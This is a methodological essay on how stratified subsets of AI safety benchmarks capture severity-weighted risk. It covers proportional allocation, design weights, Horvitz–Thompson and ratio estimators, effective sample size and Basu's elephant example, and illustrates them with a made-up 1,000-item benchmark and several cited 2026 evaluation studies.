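# How well stratified test subsets represent risk when some items matter more than others

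## Test subsets, strata and severity weights

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases that evaluators use to measure how often, and in which cases, an AI model does something harmful. Each test case, or item, may be a prompt, a clinical case, a scenario, or a task for a model that acts through software tools. Evaluators often run only some of the items, called a test subset, and they often choose them so that each category makes up the same share of the subset as it does of the benchmark. If a tenth of the benchmark's items are about medical advice, so are a tenth of the subset's.

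Stratified sampling is a sensible way to shrink a test if all items matter equally, but safety items seldom do. A rude reply and a recommendation of a lethal dose each count as one failed item, so an evaluator who wants the score to reflect the difference will give the dosing item a larger weight. When weights are unequal, a subset can match the benchmark category by category and still leave most of the weight untested, or give a very unsteady estimate of the share of the total weight on items the model fails.

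### Why evaluators run subsets

The most obvious reason to test on a subset is to save money. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, cite a cost of over 4,000 hours of GPU time, or over $10,000 in fees to commercial providers, for testing one language model on HELM, a broad suite of language tests. Those figures date from 2022 and are no guide to current prices, but the cost still rises with both the number of items and the number of runs. Developers test one model many times, to follow its checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) during training and to compare prompts and settings. Some benchmarks also need a second, commercial model to judge the answers, and each judgement adds to the cost.

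Human grading adds to the burden of a large test set. Suppose only a physician can tell whether an answer to a clinical case is dangerous, and she needs ten minutes per answer. Grading a thousand answers would take her about 167 hours, and grading a hundred would take about 17. Grading five versions of the model would take about 833 hours with a thousand answers each, or 83 hours with a hundred each.

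Subsets can work very well. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions, Maia Polo and colleagues estimated models' accuracy from 100 curated questions with an average error under 2%. But no MMLU question counts a hundred times as much as another, so this result is little evidence that subsets work on benchmarks where some items do.

### Strata

An evaluator can sort all the items into non-overlapping groups, called strata (singular stratum), and then draw a subset by sampling from each group separately. The usual strata are the categories that the benchmark already has. In HELM, for instance, they are the sub-scenarios within each larger test. Maia Polo and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that draws the same number of items from every sub-scenario, give or take one.

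An evaluator can draw the same number of items from each stratum, or draw from each in proportion to its size, which is called proportional allocation. Under proportional allocation, a stratum with twice as many items gets twice as many places in the subset. The two rules give the same result when all strata are the same size.

An evaluator can stratify the same set of items by topic (medical advice, weapons, fraud), by severity tier (mild, moderate, severe), or by both. Stratified sampling controls the subset's makeup only on the attributes that define the strata. For example, stratifying by topic alone fixes how many medical items enter the subset but leaves the number of severe items to chance.

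### Severity weights and the weighted failure rate

A severity weight is the number that says how much a failure on an item counts in the aggregate safety measure. Some writers call it an importance weight. Few benchmarks have explicit ones. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 166 of them, or 79%, rely mainly or only on the proportion of items with a binary outcome such as pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of harm at all, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. A benchmark without severity weights has not escaped the problem, however. It gives every item a weight of 1, which is also a judgement about severity, and for most safety benchmarks an odd one. (Whether anyone can assign better numbers is a separate and harder question.)

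Let N be the number of items in the benchmark, n the number in the subset, and W(A) the sum of the severity weights of all items in a set A.

> count share = n / N
>
> weight share = W(subset) / W(benchmark)
>
> weighted failure rate = W(failed items) / W(benchmark)

An evaluator can calculate a subset's count share and weight share before running any model, since the items and their weights are already on file. The weighted failure rate measures the model's performance, so it is known exactly only after a full run, and a subset gives an estimate of it. When all weights are equal, it is the ordinary failure rate, the number of failed items divided by N.

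The weighted failure rate does not fully measure risk as a safety engineer would define it. Yu and colleagues want benchmarks to treat risk as severity multiplied by likelihood, and a severity weight covers only severity. Failing an item shows that the model can go wrong on that prompt, but not how often real users send anything like it. To account for that frequency, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a benchmark's non-refusal rate by the share of such requests in real traffic. Here, "weighted risk" means only how much of the severity weight belongs to items the model fails.

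### Design weights are something else

Survey statisticians also weight the items in a sample, but by their chance of selection rather than their severity. An item's design weight is one divided by its inclusion probability, the chance that it enters the subset. De Waal and Scholtus (2023) trace the idea to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson, whose estimator uses these weights.

If an evaluator draws 10 items at random from a stratum of 100, each item has an inclusion probability of 0.1 and a design weight of 10, meaning that each tested item represents itself and nine untested items. In a take-all stratum, where the evaluator tests every item, each has an inclusion probability of 1 and a design weight of 1, because it represents only itself.

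An item can have a high severity weight and a low design weight, or the reverse. A lethal-dose item that the evaluator was certain to include might have a severity weight of 100 and a design weight of 1, while a rude-reply item included by a one-in-ten draw might have a severity weight of 1 and a design weight of 10. The design weight corrects for how the evaluator drew the subset, so it would stay the same even if rude replies were more harmful. An evaluator needs both weights to estimate the weighted failure rate from a subset. Multiplying the two weights for each failed item and summing the products gives an estimate of the total failed weight in the benchmark.

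### A benchmark of 1,000 items

A made-up benchmark shows how much a group's share of the items can differ from its share of the total severity weight. The benchmark has ten topics of 100 items each, and every topic has the same mix of severity.

| Tier | Severity weight | Items per topic | Items in all | Total weight | Share of items | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 | 90 | 900 | 900 | 90% | 32% |
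| Moderate | 10 | 9 | 90 | 900 | 9% | 32% |
| Severe | 100 | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 36% |
| All | | 100 | 1,000 | 2,800 | 100% | 100% |

The ten severe items out of a thousand carry about 36% of the total weight. If one model fails only ten mild items and another fails only the ten severe items, both have an ordinary failure rate of 1%. The first model's weighted failure rate is 10/2,800, or about 0.4%, and the second's is 1,000/2,800, or about 36%.

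The evaluator, who can test 100 items, uses the topics as strata and draws ten items at random from each. Every topic has its correct share of the subset, and the count share is 10%.

A stratified subset can miss every severe item. Each topic has one severe item among its hundred, so a draw of ten misses it with probability 0.9. The draws are independent across the ten topics, so the chance that all ten miss is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35%. When that happens, each topic's ten items come from the 99 that are not severe. Those 99 items have a total weight of 180, an average of 1.82 each, so the subset's hundred items have a combined weight of about 182 on average, or about 6.5% of the total weight of 2,800.

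The same arithmetic covers the luckier draws:

| Severe items in the subset | Share of draws | Average weight share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 39% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 19% | 13.5% |
| 3 or more | 7% | 17.7% |

The average weight share over all possible draws is exactly 10%, because every item has the same one-in-ten chance of being drawn. This offers some reassurance to someone who draws many subsets, but evaluators generally draw only one, and its share can differ from 10%.

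The evaluator has lost all evidence about a class of items with more than a third of the weight, even though the drop from 10% to 6.5% may look small. A model that fails all ten severe items and nothing else would pass every item in a subset with no severe items. Even the most common draw includes only one severe item, so it provides just one pass or fail as evidence about that class.

Matching the topics does very little to prevent this. A subset of ten mild items from each topic has a weight of 100, a weight share of 3.6%. A subset of the one severe and nine moderate items from each topic has the same topic counts, but a weight of 1,900 and a weight share of 68%.

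### Three things people call "representative"

An evaluator who publishes results from the topic-matched subset will probably describe it as representative. In four papers of 1979–80 on "representative sampling", the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller identified nine ways writers used the word, looking first at newspapers and government documents, then at science, then at statistics. Ochsner (2021), in *Representativeness of Surveys and its Analysis*, lists six and treats the other three as varieties of the sixth. The six are general acclaim for the data (the writer asks for trust and offers no evidence), the absence of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, coverage of the population, and a vague term that the writer makes precise later. Ochsner adds that the two met more confusion as they moved from the press towards the statisticians.

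The three most important ways a subset can represent a benchmark with severity weights are by resembling it, accurately estimating its result, and containing most of what matters.

Kruskal and Mosteller call a sample that resembles its population a miniature. Producing one is the oldest ambition in the field. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, describe how the Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær, who proposed sampling to the International Statistical Institute in 1895, offered his experiments as proof that an "approximate miniature" of a population was possible. A standard complaint, that anyone who knew the population well enough to copy it would not need a survey, applies less to benchmarks because the evaluator has the full list of items, with the topic and weight of each.

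The other complaint does carry over. A miniature has to match on every combination of characteristics, and the combinations multiply quickly. Ochsner repeats a calculation by Gilbert and colleagues in which eight ordinary variables, such as sex, region and income level, produce 57,600 cells to fill. The made-up benchmark has only 30 cells, ten topics by three tiers, but a one-tenth miniature is still impossible because each topic would have to supply nine mild items, nine-tenths of a moderate one and one-tenth of a severe one. A subset of 100 can match the topic counts and, with some care, the overall tier counts, but not every combination. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) states the general rule that a sample can be representative on one parameter and not on another. Naming the parameter, as in "representative by topic", gives readers a claim they can check, while "representative"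 alone is close to the general acclaim on Kruskal and Mosteller's list.

Accuracy of the estimate is a different standard. It became the dominant standard in survey statistics after *Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) compared random sampling with purposive selection, in which the sampler picks units so that the sample has the population's proportions. Neyman applied the word "representative" to the sampling procedure rather than the sample. He called a method representative if it let the statistician compute an interval from every possible sample and be wrong no more often than a limit fixed in advance, whatever the population looked like (Zhao, 2020, *Sample representation in the social sciences*). This definition doesn't depend on the make-up of the particular sample, so a very lopsided sample can come from a representative method, provided that the inclusion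 probabilities are known and the estimate uses them.

Later definitions also focus on results. *What does it mean to be "representative"?* (2022) proposes that a sample is representative of a population when its results generalise to that population, and argues that the claim is meaningless unless the population is specified. For a test subset, the population is the full benchmark. Whether the benchmark represents what users do is a separate problem that no method of drawing subsets can fix. In the benchmark literature, Maia Polo and colleagues consider selected items representative when a weighted average of the model's scores on them is close to its average score on all the items.

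Neyman's standard provides assurances only about the long run. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Frederick Stephan, who wrote in 1939 that such assurances give little comfort to "the victim of a poor draw". The evaluator whose hundred items include no severe one is such a victim. The procedure was random, every inclusion probability was known, and with the right design weights it gives the correct weighted failure rate on average over all draws. But for the model that fails only severe items, this draw gives a rate of zero when the true rate is 36%.

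In the remaining sense, a subset contains most of what matters. This is closest to coverage on Kruskal and Mosteller's list. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, nickname coverage "Noah's Ark". A strong version requires at least one unit from each relevant part of the population, in any proportions. They found that papers on AI datasets have opposing aims, with some trying to cover the range of possible inputs and others trying to mimic the population's distribution.

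Coverage of this kind counts strata regardless of their weight. Every topic-matched draw from the made-up benchmark passes the Noah's Ark test for topics, including the 35% of draws without a severe item. Requiring one item from each severity tier would exclude those draws, but it would still allow a subset with a single severe item, which leaves nine-tenths of the severe weight untested. An evaluator who cares about severity therefore needs a stricter definition of coverage than the survey literature's, and the weight share is the obvious candidate.

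A subset can hold a high share of the weight and still represent the benchmark poorly in other ways. The subset of all ten severe and all ninety moderate items holds 68% of the weight and matches the benchmark by topic, but it contains no mild items, so its mix of tiers is very different from the benchmark's. It also can't support an estimate of the model's failures on the remaining 32% of the weight, because mild items had an inclusion probability of zero and so have no design weight to correct with. Conversely, a handful of items with a tiny share of the weight may predict the full score closely if models that fail those items also tend to fail the rest.

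### Four views of a good subset

Evaluators and statisticians have defended four views of what makes a good test subset. These views differ on whether severity weights are reliable enough to guide which items are sampled, and on what an evaluator must show the subset covers before anyone relies on it.

One view is that a good subset keeps the benchmark's category proportions, because categories are easy to check and nobody has to agree on how bad each failure is. Another, which goes back to Neyman, is that almost any composition is acceptable as long as every item had a known, non-zero chance of inclusion and the evaluator corrects the estimate with design weights. Others would test severe items at a much higher rate than mild ones because they carry more weight, and would test all the severe items when there are few enough. The most recent view, from work on efficient evaluation of language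 models, is that evaluators should choose items by how well past models' results on them predict those models' scores on the full benchmark.

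## The case for matching the benchmark's category counts

The main attraction of matching category counts is that an evaluator never has to decide how much worse a lethal dose is than a rude reply. That decision makes a large difference. In the made-up benchmark, severe items have a weight of 100 and carry 36% of the total weight. They would carry 14% with a weight of 30, and about 85% with a weight of 1,000. Any one of these weights would be hard to defend against the other two. An evaluator sampling by weight would usually have to invent the weights first, and anyone who disliked them would have a reason to reject the subset.

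Matching counts also ensures that every category is represented. Each of the ten topics gets exactly ten items in the subset of 100. A plain random draw of 100 would give each topic ten items only on average, and a topic could easily get seven or thirteen.

A matched subset is also easy to audit. Anyone with the list of items and their categories can recount it in a few minutes, without access to the model or clinical training, and would notice if a developer had dropped the weapons questions. If the evaluator also publishes the random seed (the number that fixes a computer's random choices), outsiders can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody swapped hard items for easy ones within a topic.

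### Every item has the same chance

Suppose a benchmark has N items in H categories, and the evaluator wants a subset of n items. Category h has N_h items, and the evaluator draws n_h of them at random. Proportional allocation sets n_h = n × N_h / N. Equal allocation draws the same number of items from each category, so n_h = n / H.

Under proportional allocation, the average weight share over all possible draws equals the count share. The proof takes two lines, with w_i for the severity weight of item i:

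> chance that item i enters the subset = n_h / N_h = (n × N_h / N) / N_h = n / N
>
> average weight share = (sum of w_i × n / N) / (sum of w_i) = n / N

So the method is not biased against severe items, and because the weights cancel, it is not biased under any other set of weights either. A physician who would give lethal-dose items a weight of 1,000 and a colleague who would give them 10 can both accept the draw as fair without agreeing on the weight. This is probably the best argument for the method.

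The proof requires the evaluator to draw items at random within each category and to draw the same fraction of every category. It concerns an average over draws, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum weight share for any one subset.

### Stratified subsets in use

The scheme for subsampling HELM that Maia Polo and colleagues describe comes from 2023 work by Perlitz and colleagues. They found that HELM used more examples per dataset than it needed and that its value came from the variety of its datasets. Their stratified subsets largely preserved the ranking of models. The scheme takes the same number of examples from each sub-scenario, which suits a benchmark whose score is a simple average of sub-scenario scores, where each sub-scenario counts equally whatever its size. Maia Polo and colleagues call the scheme the simplest approach they tested, but warn that its estimates can be far off.

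A more recent case shows what an evaluator gives up by departing from proportional allocation. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents that use software tools notice risks and act safely. A panel of AI judges labels the agents' behaviour, so the researchers checked the panel against human annotators. They drew 251 items and kept 243, stratifying the draw to include every label and cases where the panel was unanimous, divided or tied. They wanted to cover easy and difficult cases, and do not describe the sample as proportional.

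The panel agreed with the humans about whether an action was safe in 37 of the 38 cases where the panel was unanimous, but in only 29 of the 46 where it was divided. The overall figure of 79% therefore depends on how many cases of each kind the researchers drew. If the panel were unanimous on 80% of all outputs, the same two rates would imply agreement of about 90%. With a proportional sample, the plain average would have been a fair estimate without this adjustment.

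Shang and colleagues did use proportional allocation in another check, which tested whether asking agents to write out their reasoning changed the results. They drew 150 of the benchmark's 1,249 scenarios, keeping the proportions of its 12 kinds of scenario. Half of the 150 had a safe way to fulfil the user's request. They also report results for the full benchmark, so we can see how well the subset represents it. The table gives the percentage of unsafe actions under the original prompt.

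| Model | Full benchmark | Subset of 150 | Full, no safe path | Subset, no safe path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.9 | 19.4 | 26.8 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.7 | 17.3 | 33.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Turbo | 41.6 | 42.0 | 71.2 | 69.3 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 39.2 | 42.1 | 62.9 | 70.8 |

The subset's overall rates are within three points of the full benchmark's, which is good for an eighth of the items. It separates the two safer models from the two less safe ones, but it puts GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the full benchmark ranks them in the opposite order. On scenarios with no safe path, where most of the unsafe actions occur, its rates are off by almost eight points for two of the models. All four models faced the same 150 scenarios, so these results come from one draw rather than four, and some of the difference may be run-to-run variation in the models.

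### How chance lowers the weight share

Proportional allocation would fix the weight share exactly if all the items in a category had the same severity. For example, if a benchmark has 100 dosing items that each weigh 10 and 100 etiquette items that each weigh 1, its total weight is 1,100. Any ten items from each category together weigh 110, or 10% of the total.

If each category instead has 50 items of weight 10 and 50 of weight 1, the total weight and the category counts stay the same, but the subset's weight can range from 20 to 200, or 1.8% to 18.2% of the total. The extremes are very unlikely, and about three draws in four land between 8% and 12%. But matching the category counts no longer fixes the subset's weight share, because severity now varies within each category.

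In that example, a draw is as likely to land above 10% as below it. Skewed weights change this. If a category has 99 items of weight 1 and one item of weight 99, its total weight is 198. When ten items are drawn at random, there is a 90% chance that they miss the heavy item and hold about 5% of the weight, and a 10% chance that they include it and hold about 55%. The average is still 10%, as the proof requires, but an evaluator who draws once will most likely get about half that.

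Both of these shortfalls are due to chance. They have no fixed direction over many draws, and they shrink as the subset grows. How fast they shrink matters a good deal to someone who can use only one subset.

### How far single draws stray

The best recent evidence comes from a study of AI agents that repair code, *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Each item is a real bug report or feature request, and the score is the percentage of items the agent resolves. The researchers chose subsets using only an agent's earlier runs, then compared each subset's score with the full score on later runs. They repeated each random selection method 500 times.

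One of the study's methods stratified by repository, the software project that an item comes from. This was the closest the study came to matching topics, and it hardly helped. In tests where the agent's underlying model changed between runs, 5% subsets had an average error of 10.9 points both with repository strata and with no strata. Grouping items by how often the agent had passed them before, and sampling proportionally from those groups, cut the error to 7.5 points. Categories improve accuracy only to the extent that models do better in some than in others, and repository apparently predicted difficulty poorly. Safety topics may predict it better, but that would need checking for each benchmark, because matching the category counts doesn't show it.

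Even the pass-count strata, the best of the random methods, left a wide gap between ordinary and unlucky draws. These are the errors in percentage points when the model changed:

| Subset size | Average error | Largest miss, typical draw | Largest miss, 1-in-20 draw | Largest miss, worst of 500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 14.4 | 23.8 | 34.6 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 9.6 | 15.9 | 22.9 |
| 20% | 3.3 | 6.4 | 10.5 | 15.1 |
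| 30% | 2.5 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 11.4 |

The average here is a root-mean-square error, which counts large misses more heavily than small ones. The "largest miss" columns usually overstate the error a developer would see when testing one new version on one subset, because each takes the biggest error across many combinations of earlier and later runs. But these columns are summaries too, and individual cases can be worse. In one case that Ayyad and colleagues describe, the agent resolved all 12 items in the subset but only 43% of the full set in the same run, an error of 57 points.

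Going from 5% to 30% of a test set means running six times as many items, but it cuts the worst miss only to about a third, from 34.6 points to 11.4. Sampling theory predicts this for random error in general, which is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, though Ayyad and colleagues present it as a particular weakness of random draws in the worst case. Their test sets had 250 items each, and for a move from 12 items to 75 the theory gives a reduction by a factor of 2.9. The average error in the table falls by almost the same factor. The worst error therefore shrinks about as fast as the average error, but an evaluator who wants to reduce it by testing more items will need many more of them.

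The study counts every item once, with no severity weights, so its errors show how much scores vary between draws but don't directly measure missed severity.

Ayyad and colleagues did measure a useful stand-in for weight, which is the cost of running each item. They counted the tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and that providers charge for) used on each of 500 items, and found that some items cost up to 492 times as much as others. They then drew 10,000 random subsets of each size, without strata. The 10% subsets used 10.0% of the tokens on average, as the proof implies. In the run with the widest spread, the middle 95% of draws used from 5.7% to 15.0%. For 5% subsets the range was 2.1% to 8.9%. If severity were spread as unevenly as cost, a random 10% subset could easily have 6% of the weight.

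### How bias lowers the weight share

Other shortfalls occur because the evaluator has broken one of the proof's two conditions. Drawing again does not help with these, because they appear in every draw or in the average over all draws.

Equal allocation breaks the condition that every category be sampled at the same rate. Suppose a benchmark has 800 medical items of weight 5 and 200 spam items of weight 1, for a total weight of 4,200. A proportional subset of 100 has 80 medical items and 20 spam items, with a weight of 420, or 10% of the total. An equal split of 50 and 50 has a weight of 300, or only 7.1%. If the weights were swapped, the total would be 1,800 and the equal split would hold 16.7% of it, which is too much for a 10% sample. Equal allocation undersamples large categories, so it underrepresents severe items when they are concentrated in those categories.

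Rounding can also leave very small categories out of a subset. AURA-Eval has 10 scenarios that bury a risky request among harmless tasks and 13 that vary where a risky instruction comes from. In a proportional subset of 40, these groups' shares would be 0.3 and 0.4 of an item. Both round to zero, so every draw would leave out both groups.

An evaluator who wants severe items represented might stratify by both topic and severity tier, but this can exclude them entirely. In the made-up benchmark, a tenth of each topic's moderate items rounds up to one, and a tenth of its severe items rounds down to zero. The subset still has ten items per topic, but nine are mild, one is moderate and none is severe. Its weight share is 6.8% in every draw. Stratifying by topic alone would include at least one severe item in 65% of draws.

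Ayyad and colleagues saw signs of the same problem when they split their pass-count groups further by repository, which raised the average error of 5% subsets by 11%. In another of their datasets, where one agent repeated the same items, the error with the finer strata rose from 3.4 to 5.4 points as the subset grew from 10% to 20%. They attributed this to strata too small for reliable proportional sampling. Evaluators can merge small strata or round at random, so that a stratum whose proportional share is 0.3 of an item gets one item in 30% of draws. Random rounding restores each item's equal chance of selection, but guaranteeing every stratum at least one item is a mild form of unequal allocation.

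Choosing items by judgement within a category breaks the other condition, that items be drawn at random. Ayyad and colleagues got their lowest errors on small subsets by picking, from each pass-count group, the items on which the agent's past behaviour was most typical. With a 5% subset, the largest error was 12.9 points, compared with 14.4 for a typical random draw. They warn that such a subset may miss unusual failures when the agent's design changes. Because the selection is fixed, if severe items tend to produce unusual behaviour, they will be underrepresented in every run.

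The last source of bias is that severe items are often the hardest to run. An agent task with serious consequences may take hours and many tokens, a test of a working cyberattack may need an isolated network, and only cleared staff may be allowed to read questions about pathogens. An evaluator under pressure will be tempted to replace such items with others from the same category. Severe items may also drop out unintentionally. Shang and colleagues report six cases in which a frontier model returned nothing, and they attribute these to the provider's safety filters reacting to sensitive content. These cases are a tiny share of the more than 6,000 attempts by those models, but the filters were not removing scenarios at random.

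Suppose the evaluator of the made-up benchmark cannot run five of the ten severe items and draws ten items per topic from the rest. The topic counts are still perfect, but the average weight share falls from 10% to 8.2%. If the evaluator cannot run any of the severe items, it falls to 6.5%. Checking the category counts cannot reveal either loss. Checking the weight share cannot reveal the first loss if the evaluator has also deleted the five items from the benchmark's list, because the total weight is then 2,300 instead of 2,800 and the subset appears to hold its full 10%.

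## The case for correcting the estimate with design weights

A subset with the wrong share of the weight can still give the right answer on average if the evaluator knows each item's chance of selection. In the benchmark of 800 medical items of weight 5 and 200 spam items of weight 1, a subset of 50 medical and 50 spam items holds only 7.1% of the weight. Each medical item had a 1-in-16 chance of selection and each spam item a 1-in-4 chance, so a tested medical item stands for 16 items and a tested spam item for 4. The subset's medical items have a total weight of 250 and its spam items 50, and 250 × 16 + 50 × 4 = 4,200, the weight of the whole benchmark. Multiplying the weights of failed items by the same factors estimates the total weight of failures in the benchmark, so the evaluator doesn't need to redraw the subset.

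This is Neyman's standard of representativeness applied to a test subset, and it works only if every item's chance of selection is above zero.

### An estimate that is right on average

Let w_i be the severity weight of item i and π_i its inclusion probability. Let y_i be 1 if the model fails the item and 0 if it passes. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each failed item's severity weight by its inclusion probability and adds up the results:

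> true failed weight = sum of w_i × y_i over all N items
>
> estimated failed weight = sum of w_i × y_i / π_i over the sampled items

Dividing the estimate by the benchmark's total weight, which the evaluator knows from the list of items, gives an estimate of the weighted failure rate.

To see why the estimator is unbiased, let I_i be 1 if item i enters the subset and 0 if it doesn't. The average of I_i over all possible draws is π_i, by the definition of an inclusion probability. The estimate is the sum of I_i × w_i × y_i / π_i over all N items, so:

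> average estimate = sum of π_i × w_i × y_i / π_i = sum of w_i × y_i

The proof requires no assumptions about which items the model fails or how severity varies within topics. Like the proof for proportional allocation, it holds for any set of severity weights, so a physician who disagrees with the chosen weights can substitute her own after the run without drawing a new subset.

Here is a deliberately lopsided subset of 100 items from the made-up benchmark of 1,000, with invented results:

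| Tier | Items | Tested | Design weight | Failures found | Estimated failed weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 900 | 60 | 15 | 6 | 6 × 1 × 15 = 90 |
| Moderate | 90 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 3 × 10 × 3 = 90 |
| Severe | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 × 100 × 1 = 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | | 11 | 380 |

The estimated weighted failure rate is 380/2,800, or 13.6%. An evaluator who forgot the design weights would divide the failed severity weight in the subset, 236, by the subset's total of 1,360 and get 17.4%. The severe tier has too much influence on that figure because the subset has ten times the normal share of severe items.

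### What the correction costs

However, a single corrected estimate can be far off. The model that fails only the ten severe items has a true weighted failure rate of 36%. In a topic-matched draw, each severe item in the subset adds 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 to the estimated failed weight, or 36 percentage points to the rate. The estimate is 0% in 35% of draws, 36% in 39% and 71% in 19%. In the other 7%, it is at least 107%, which is impossible for a failure rate.

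Evaluators can't detect the worst of these draws from the standard error, because they calculate it from the sampled results. A subset with no failures gives an estimate of zero with a standard error of zero.

A more general measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. Write a_i for the combined weight w_i / π_i, and treat the estimate as an average of passes and failures weighted by a_i. Suppose that items fail independently, all with the same probability p, so that each result has a variance of p(1 − p). Then:

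> variance of the weighted average = p(1 − p) × (sum of a_i²) / (sum of a_i)²
>
> variance of a plain average of m items = p(1 − p) / m

The two variances are equal when

> m = (sum of a_i)² / (sum of a_i²)

This m is the effective sample size. The design effect is the actual number of items divided by m, which is the factor by which the unequal weights inflate the variance.

A 100-item subset that matches the made-up benchmark's tiers by count has 90 mild items, 9 moderate and 1 severe. Every item has the same inclusion probability, so that probability cancels and only the severity weights matter. The weights sum to 90 + 90 + 100 = 280, and their squares sum to 90 + 900 + 10,000 = 10,990. The effective sample size is 280² / 10,990, or about 7, and the design effect is about 14. At a true failure rate of 10%, the standard error is the square root of 0.09 / 7.13, or about 11 percentage points,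 compared with 3 points for 100 equally weighted items.

Even "10%, give or take 11" makes the estimate look more stable than it is, because the one severe item has 36% of the subset's weight. The estimate averages about 6% when the model passes that item, which happens nine times in ten, and about 42% when it fails.

The formula also assumes that severe items fail as often as the rest. For the model that fails only severe items, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate from a topic-matched draw has a standard error of 34 points, three times as large. The effective sample size is therefore useful as a quick check before the run, but it doesn't guarantee precision.

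The lopsided subset in the table has an effective sample size of about 56. Its severe items have large severity weights but small design weights, which partly offset each other. This offset is the main reason some evaluators would set the number of items per tier by severity.

### Basu's elephants

The best-known attack on the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is a story that the statistician Debabrata Basu told in a 1971 essay. A circus owner wants to ship 50 elephants and needs a rough estimate of their total weight. Records from three years earlier show that one elephant, Sambo, was about average in weight, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this is not a random sample. They compromise on a plan that gives Sambo a 99 in 100 chance of being selected and each of the other 49 a 1 in 4,900 chance.

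They draw Sambo, as expected. The owner is about to multiply Sambo's weight by 50 when the statistician explains that the unbiased estimate is that weight times 100/99. The owner asks what the estimate would have been if they had drawn Jumbo, the largest elephant in the herd. The statistician says he would have multiplied Jumbo's weight by 4,900, and he loses his job.

The estimator is unbiased, but no single draw gives a usable estimate. If every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, the herd weighs 200. The estimate is about 4 tonnes in 99 draws out of 100 and 19,600 tonnes in the other one, which averages to exactly 200.

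The plan fails because the inclusion probabilities are unrelated to the elephants' weights. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate varies little between samples when π_i is roughly proportional to the quantity the estimator adds up, which for a benchmark is w_i × y_i. An evaluator could repeat the statistician's mistake by giving a severe item a small chance of selection because it is expensive to run. If an item of weight 100 is selected with probability 1 in 200 and the model fails it, that item alone adds 20,000 to the estimated failed weight of a benchmark whose total weight is 2,800.

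Defenders of design weights usually reply that Basu's statistician chose a bad plan and then stuck with the wrong estimator for it. A ratio estimator divides by the sum of the sampled items' combined weights:

> estimated weighted failure rate = (sum of w_i × y_i / π_i) / (sum of w_i / π_i), both over the sampled items

The equivalent for the circus is to estimate the average weight of an elephant and multiply it by 50. If Sambo is the only elephant in the sample, the estimate is 50 times Sambo's weight, as the owner wanted. If it is Jumbo, the estimate is 50 times Jumbo's weight, which is too high but still plausible for a herd of elephants.

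On a benchmark, the ratio estimate can't exceed 100%. For the model that fails only severe items, a topic-matched draw with two severe items gives about 53% instead of 71%, and one with three gives about 63% instead of 107%. A draw with none still gives zero. The ratio estimate is also biased, averaging about 29% over all draws when the true rate is 36%. Textbooks treat this bias as small because it shrinks as the sample grows, but the effective sample size here is only 7.

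Model-assisted estimators use more of what the evaluator already knows. The evaluator predicts a failure probability m_i for every item in the benchmark, adds up the predictions, and uses the sample only to correct them:

> estimated failed weight = sum of w_i × m_i over all N items + sum of w_i × (y_i − m_i) / π_i over the sampled items

If the evaluator fixes the predictions before the draw, the corrected estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are poor, and good predictions leave little to correct. Suppose an earlier version of the model, tested on every item, failed exactly the ten severe ones, and the evaluator uses those results as the predictions. If the new version fails exactly the same items, every draw gives the correct 36%, even a draw with no severe items.

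If the developers have since fixed all ten failures, though, a draw with no severe items still gives 36%, because nothing in it contradicts the old results. A draw with one severe item gives zero, which is correct, and a draw with two gives minus 36%. The estimate is right on average, but when the sample contains no severe items, the evaluator reports only the prediction for them.

### Design weights in use

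Evaluators today mostly use design weights to check automated graders. They have humans grade a small sample that overrepresents rare or doubtful cases, then weight the results to match the full set. Three studies from 2026 did some version of this, but none multiplied the design weights by severity weights, so their problem was easier than one where severity matters.

The most straightforward example is *DEPTHBENCHCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether language models can write computer-aided design programs that still produce correct parts after someone changes the dimensions. An automated judge marked each edited part pass or fail, and two experts then graded 800 of the records. To choose those 800, the researchers divided the records into 40 strata by model, type of edit and the judge's verdict, and took 20 from each. A stratum with N_h records and n_h graded ones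 got a weight of N_h / n_h.

The judge had failed half of each model's graded records, so without weights the failure rate from its grades would be 50% for all five models. With weights, it was 9.6% for GPT-4.1 mini and 44.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The experts' weighted rates were 9.1% and 48.3%, so the judge had missed some of Claude's failures. That 3.7-point gap depends on very few records. The judge passed 80 of the sampled Claude records, and each counts for about 0.7 points on average, so about five of them account for the whole gap.

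Yang and colleagues also measured a source of uncertainty that the formula for unequal weights leaves out. Their models wrote several programs for each design task, and programs for the same task tended to succeed or fail together. In simulated repeat draws, 95% confidence intervals that treated the programs as independent contained the true failure rate only 91.8% of the time on average, and 86.8% of the time for GPT-5.5. Intervals that accounted for the grouping contained it 95.3% and 94.4% of the time, respectively.

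Kish's design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ for groups of m items whose results have a correlation of ρ. The formula also applies to safety benchmarks, which often contain reworded versions of one prompt. If the ten severe items were two scenarios in five wordings each, and results within each scenario had a correlation of 0.8, the design effect would be 4.2 and the ten items would be equivalent to about 2.4 independent ones.

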